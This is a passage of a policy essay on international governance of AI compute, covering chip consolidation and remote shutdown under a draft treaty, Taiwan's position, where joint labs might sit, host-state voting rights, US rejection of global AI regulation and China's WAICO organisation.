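Scher and colleagues would consolidate compute rather than spread it evenly. Within 120 days of their agreement's entry into force, each member would gather every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body. A large data centre could stay where it is, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the Technical Body could tell it to merge some. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval.

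The draft leaves much detail to annexes, and none of its fifteen articles protects inspectors from arrest or requires the host to keep the power on. The omission about power is less serious, because a power cut does no harm if the aim is to prevent training, and the draft already makes owners switch off chips that the Technical Body cannot monitor adequately. The greater danger is that a government expels the inspectors and keeps the chips running.

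The draft suggests a mechanism that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. But the United States and China could apparently each veto its use on chips on their own soil.

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger options, which they left out of the draft to keep deterrence to a minimum:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. Neither would need the other's vote, but a hacker or an angry government could do enormous damage.
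- New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. If a host threw out the inspectors, the others would simply stop renewing the approval, so deadlock would stop the chips.
- Members could put important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. In this case the host's power to seize the hardware is the safeguard.

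The first two depend on secure mechanisms in the chips. The drafters think developing these could take another two to five years, and retrofitting existing chips a year or two more, so for now the hardware's location matters a great deal.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign the agreement as a state if China led the coalition. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which the IAEA inspects its facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. The government in Taipei ratified the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1970, before it lost China's seat at the United Nations, although Scher and colleagues describe Taiwan as following the treaty without having signed it. The nuclear arrangement therefore continued an existing commitment, which is easier than creating a new one.

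The arrangement would have to treat Taiwan as a member for most purposes. The draft allows only members to own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips and chipmaking capacity, and presumptively bans exports of chipmaking equipment to non-members.

Even then, China would have considerable power over Taiwan's factories. AI chip production must stop wherever monitoring is not in place, and can resume only when the Technical Body declares the monitoring acceptable. China could apparently veto that declaration and keep a Taiwanese factory from restarting. The United States could do the same to a Chinese factory, but Taiwan has no veto of its own to bargain with. It would be fairer to let production resume once inspectors certify the monitoring, without a further decision that a Council member could veto.

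### Where a joint laboratory might go

A joint laboratory needs more from its host than a monitoring body does, because a power cut would stop its work. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting MAGIC in a country like Singapore, for its technical expertise, political stability and good relations with both the United States and China. They compare the laboratory to CERN and ITER (the international fusion reactor in France), which also concentrate unique equipment in one place. Their choice reduces the risk that the United States or China, as host, would seize the laboratory, but it places the world's most advanced AI in a small country that could not defend it against either.

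Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* proposes a multilateral institute at an American academic institution, possibly with satellite centres. Using an existing campus would save time and help protect academic independence. The institute's main backer would be the National Science Foundation, a government agency, so the United States could cripple the institute by withdrawing money, even if it left the facilities alone. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* does not name a site for GUARD.

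The proposed compute-resources organisation would start with a few large existing training centres, which it might later merge. Most of those are American, so it would begin with the imbalance that the 1946 consultants wanted to remove. It would rely on remote shutdown and perhaps on destruction devices installed in advance. It would also put its sites far from cities, so that states could bomb a captured one with fewer casualties.

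### One site or four

Suppose an authority owns 400,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, and divides them equally among four countries. If one host seized its site and started a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, its 100,000 chips would need about 117 days to finish at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100.

| Case | Compute seized | Time for the seizing side | Time for the other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
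| Single site, seized by its host | 100% | 29 days | Cannot do the run |
| Four sites, one seized, other three pool their chips | 25% | 117 days | 39 days |
| Four sites, one seized, other three act separately | 25% | 117 days | 117 days each |
| Four sites, two hosts seize theirs together | 50% | 58 days | 58 days |

With four sites, a state that seized one would gain no lead over the other states, which could finish first if they worked together. With a single site, the state that seized it would have all the authority's compute and about a month's work left to do. Governments would then have much less time to respond than after the seizure of an atomic plant, when Baruch thought a country might need a year to make a bomb.

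Spreading the chips across several host states makes at least one seizure more likely. If each host independently has a 5% chance of seizing its site in a given decade, the chance of at least one seizure rises from 5% with one site to about 19% with four. The average share of compute lost is the same either way, but with four sites a total loss is extremely unlikely. In practice, however, one seizure might prompt the other hosts to take their own sites before anyone else could.

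The example also leaves out compute that the authority does not own. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. Suppose the authority pools 40 of the world's 100 units in four equal sites, one of them American, and the other 60 stay under national control in those proportions. By seizing its site, the United States would raise its total from 45 units to 55, more than everyone else combined. If China hosted and seized a site, its total would rise from 9 units to 19. To keep the United States below half even after a seizure, the authority would have to place fewer than five of its 40 units there.

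The example also doesn't account for copying. A country that seized one of four data centres might find a complete copy of the model that all four trained together, whereas a country that seized one of four uranium stockpiles in 1946 would have had only that stockpile. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so dividing the hardware equally would offer little protection. The authority could split each model between sites, but this would slow its work and let any host interrupt it. If it kept finished models at only one or two sites, fewer hosts could steal them, but those hosts would need closer supervision than the rest.

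### What vote should a host have?

At existing bodies such as the IAEA and CERN, hosting gives a state no extra formal power. Austria and Kazakhstan, which host IAEA facilities, have no right to a seat on its Board, and CERN's host states vote like any other member.

A seat by right makes more sense for a country that hosts a compute authority's hardware. The host accepts the risk that other states will attack the site, and it needs to know what is happening there. A government with a seat would also have other ways to object before cutting the power. But a large data centre may stand for decades, so the seat would be nearly permanent, and countries would compete to host sites in order to get a seat. The case is weak for a body that only monitors national data centres, because dozens of countries might qualify.

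An extra vote for the host is harder to justify, since the host already has physical control of the site. On a board of 15 with one vote per member, four hosts would need four other members to reach a majority of eight. If each host had two votes, the total would be 19 and the majority ten, so the hosts would need only two others.

The opposite rule would bar a host from voting on its own site. This is sensible for inspections and shutdowns, where the host may be the suspect. On the same board, with one vote each, the three other hosts and the eleven members without sites could vote. Even if the three hosts opposed a shutdown because they feared being next, eight of the eleven could order it, since eight is a majority of the full board of fifteen.

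The host has legitimate interests in fire safety, the load on its electricity grid and the size of the site. The host-state agreement can protect these directly, so the host doesn't need an extra vote on the board. For example, the agreement can require the host's consent to any expansion, as CERN needed France's consent to expand.

A sensible combination would guarantee the host of jointly owned hardware a seat for as long as the site operates. The host would have one ordinary vote but could not vote on inspecting or shutting down that site. This exclusion should cover only decisions about a particular site, not general rules such as the training threshold. Otherwise the United States would lose its vote on most of the authority's business because so many of the chips are there.

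## Would the leading AI powers join, and would other states accept fewer seats?

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, and in 2026 the United States, which has most of the hardware, rejected international control of AI altogether. China favoured some form of control and began to set up an organisation with written voting rules but no power over training runs.

### The American refusal

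In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the members of a new scientific panel on AI. The United States voted against and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Another 74 members abstained or did not take part, so more than half of the 193 members supported the panel, but fewer than two thirds (129).

The panel assesses evidence. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that neither the panel nor the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, can produce binding regulation. The United States was therefore already objecting to something much weaker than a body that could license training.

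In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected a global framework for governing AI and urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Department of Justice would watch the technology. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), adds that he dismissed AI safety advocates' warnings and compared them to warnings about climate change.

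None of these objections is about seats or votes. A veto matters little to a government that doubts the danger and sees no need for the body, so better terms would probably not have changed the American answer in 2026. The proposals depend on the American government coming to fear advanced AI. That is conceivable, since several leaders of the American AI industry called for a coordinated slowdown shortly before Trump spoke.

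### China's organisation in Shanghai

China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It is also founding a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no country had formally announced it would join until 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

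WAICO's first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and the Netherlands are not on the list.

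On 6 November, China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the newspaper 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The organization had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so in early November it still needed two more.

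WAICO has a Secretariat and a Council. Every member has a seat on the Council, so there is no smaller governing board to compete for. According to Magliveras, the Council needs two thirds of all members for a quorum and must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a decision passes with two thirds of the members present and voting.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if everyone attends | Votes to block if everyone attends |
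|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

The table assumes that everyone present votes. Abstentions would lower the number of votes needed to pass a decision. Magliveras puts the minimum for 29 members at 13 votes, but 13 out of 20 is just under two thirds. He also worries that in an organisation of three, one state could pass a decision alone. That could happen only if the other state present abstained, because one vote out of two is half.

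China has one vote and no veto in WAICO, so a leading AI power has agreed to a rule under which smaller states can outvote it. This is a bigger concession than the United States and China would make under the two-member Council in the MIRI draft. But the stakes are far lower, because WAICO is to deal only with civilian AI, and its functions include training people, coordinating standards and matching countries that need AI services with countries that supply them.

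Formal equality may also give members less influence than it appears to. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, and has much more advanced AI than most of the other members. Members will pay according to the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and the Council can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments. SESEC leaves open whether the structure will produce genuine pluralism or lead members to adopt China-led standards. CEIAS, a European research institute, is more critical. It calls WAICO an attempt to normalise an alternative to rights-based governance, but says its ambition has so far exceeded its impact.

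SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members have nearly half of the world's population, but national figures add up to about 40%. China probably has most of the members' compute, and it has about 10% of the world's total according to Epoch AI. WAICO therefore represents a large share of the people AI might affect but only a small share of the hardware a compute authority would control.

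### Must a board mirror power?

Both the MIRI draft and Forethought's plan for a joint project rely on some version of the argument that the treaty must give leading states control, because those states can refuse to join or can leave, and a body without them cannot limit AI.

The premise about leaving is legally sound. Most of the draft treaties let members withdraw with six to twelve months' notice, and Magliveras reports that WAICO requires at least a year. North Korea's 1993 announcement that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed that even a weak state can use such a clause to resist inspection. But leaving has consequences, and other states can make them worse. If Taiwan and the Netherlands belonged to the authority, they could in principle stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines to a state that left. This threat would be harder to carry out against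 the United States than against other states, because Taiwan relies on American military support.

How much a body could do without the leading AI powers depends on its purpose. A body seeking a global halt to training would be nearly powerless without the United States, because a cap that did not bind it would leave out about 72% of the world's AI compute. More modest aims are possible without American support. The General Assembly appointed its AI panel over American opposition, and the European Union regulates AI sold in its market without US approval, although it cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas.

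If the power to wreck an agreement earns a state control over it, dozens of states outside the leading AI powers also have a claim. At the speed assumed for the seized data centre in the earlier example, 1,000 H100 chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. States other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's compute, and many of them could assemble a cluster of that size. A halt run by two governments would fail if a few of these states ignored it.

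Even if both premises hold, leading states do not necessarily need control. They need to be in the treaty and to be protected from a majority that would exploit them. A treaty can meet both needs without giving them control by requiring their ratification before it takes effect, letting them withdraw, or giving them a veto over a short list of decisions, such as raising the training threshold, while leaving inspections and appointments to a majority. Forethought lists a low risk of exploitation and high compliance among the advantages of unanimity. Those advantages are a reason to give the United States a veto, but they are equally a reason to give one to the Netherlands, which would be giving up sales of its most valuable export.

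It is also unclear how a board could mirror power. If votes were proportional to compute, the United States would control the board, and China would be unlikely to sign. Giving each of them a veto would reflect a judgement that either could ruin the agreement alone, even though their shares of the world's chips are far from equal. That judgement is reasonable today but could be wrong in ten years, and the IAEA's stalled board enlargement suggests that the seats would not change to reflect a new one.

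### The case from consent

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of the WAICO agreement. At the conference the next day, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a say, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the General Assembly in September, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

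The moral argument for including more states is that people in every country would suffer if someone lost control of a dangerous system, so their governments should help decide how much risk anyone may take. A board of two or nine states leaves out most governments. Forethought accepts this criticism of its plan.

Denying members a vote could also weaken compliance. Under the MIRI draft, a member without a vote would have to gather its chips into monitored buildings, admit foreign inspectors and stop some of its scientists from working. Its own officials would do most of this work, and a government that had no part in making the rules may do it slowly or badly without openly breaking the treaty. The two leading powers do not have enough inspectors or intelligence officers to watch everyone. In 1946 the Soviet Union objected that it would be outvoted, and it was strong enough to stay out.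 Smaller states would have the same complaint about a two-member board, but would find it harder to refuse to sign.

Other states have accepted unequal terms before. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which wrote the UN Charter, Herbert Evatt of Australia tried to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the peaceful settlement of disputes. The great powers said there would be no United Nations without the veto. Evatt's amendment failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, and the smaller states signed the Charter anyway. Almost every state has since joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which allows only five of its members to keep nuclear weapons.

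The second case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is more useful for AI because the states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons got something in return. They gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, access to civil nuclear technology, and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate about disarmament. India never joined, and has long called the treaty discriminatory. A compute authority could offer its lesser members safe models and computing time for hospitals and universities, and set a date for reviewing the leading states' privileges. Some states would probably accept fewer seats on those terms. They would have less reason to accept if, as in the MIRI draft, the two leading powers could amend the authority's founding treaty without them.

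The argument from consent also has a weakness, because equal votes record the agreement of governments, and some WAICO members do not hold free elections. And a majority of states can represent a minority of people.

China would have to reconcile these arguments if it took one of two seats on a council. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as committed to "extensive consultation", and Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. A private arrangement with Washington that bound 37 partners without giving them a vote would openly contradict that position. China might therefore press for more seats than the MIRI draft provides. It might also take the veto and explain it to the others later, as the permanent members did in 1945.

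### Strengthening what already exists

Roberts, Hine and colleagues argued in *Global AI governance* (2024) that governments were unlikely to create a powerful new AI body and should strengthen existing ones instead. In 2026 the United States would not endorse even a panel of scientists, which supports their prediction.

States could strengthen several existing bodies besides the panel and the Global Dialogue. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has had a recommendation on AI since 2019, and the Council of Europe concluded a treaty on AI and human rights in 2024. But Magliveras found in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed that treaty and none had ratified it. Using existing bodies avoids a fight over seats on a new board, but states would still be reluctant to be bound.

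In September Guterres asked for something between the two, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk in which the leading countries would share information about emerging dangers. Countries would not need to vote on each other's training runs, so most of the disputes over voting rules would disappear. Shared information and national laws may be largely enough if the main risks from the next training runs are accidents and misuse that governments can correct afterwards. But if a single run could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a warning would help only if somebody had the authority to stop the run.

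### Joining by degrees

Several proposals include options between full membership and staying out, the mildest of which is an observer seat. WAICO's Council can give one to any non-member state, according to SESEC, so the United States could follow its work without accepting any duty. The MIRI draft's Council could also invite other states to its debates. Observer status suits a powerful state that chooses not to join, but for a small state that wants a vote, it is closer to what some IAEA members called "second-class membership" in 1961.

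Staged entry starts with a few states and adds the rest later. MIRI suggests it for the Council, and WAICO can begin with three members while others ratify. The first members could write the working rules to suit themselves. Intelsat is a moderately encouraging example, because the United States gave up its majority of votes when permanent agreements replaced the interim ones. It would be safer to put the timetable in the treaty, so that new members gain their votes on a set date without the founders' permission.

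Conditional membership, as in Guerreschi's plan, addresses the fear of joining first, because neither the United States nor China would be bound until both had joined. Under the alternatives, either the first state to join or the whole treaty would be vulnerable to the state that stays out.

| Entry rule | Neither power joins | One joins | Both join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three states (WAICO) | The body works without them | One is bound and the other is free | Both are bound |
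| Every listed state must ratify (test-ban treaty) | No treaty in force | No treaty in force | In force once the other listed states ratify |
| Suspended membership (Guerreschi) | The body works without them | The body works, and neither is bound | Both are bound |

Under suspension, as under the test-ban rule, a state gives up little by ratifying first. Suspension also lets the other states start work in the meantime. A state that stays out has less power than one on the test-ban treaty's list, because it can keep its rival free of the rules but cannot stop the body from existing.

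The suspended state would have no vote while the others wrote the rules, and might reject those rules when its turn came to join. Giving it an observer's seat until then would help. It would also help if the early members settled inspections, staffing and the budget first, and left the training threshold to a vote after both powers had joined.
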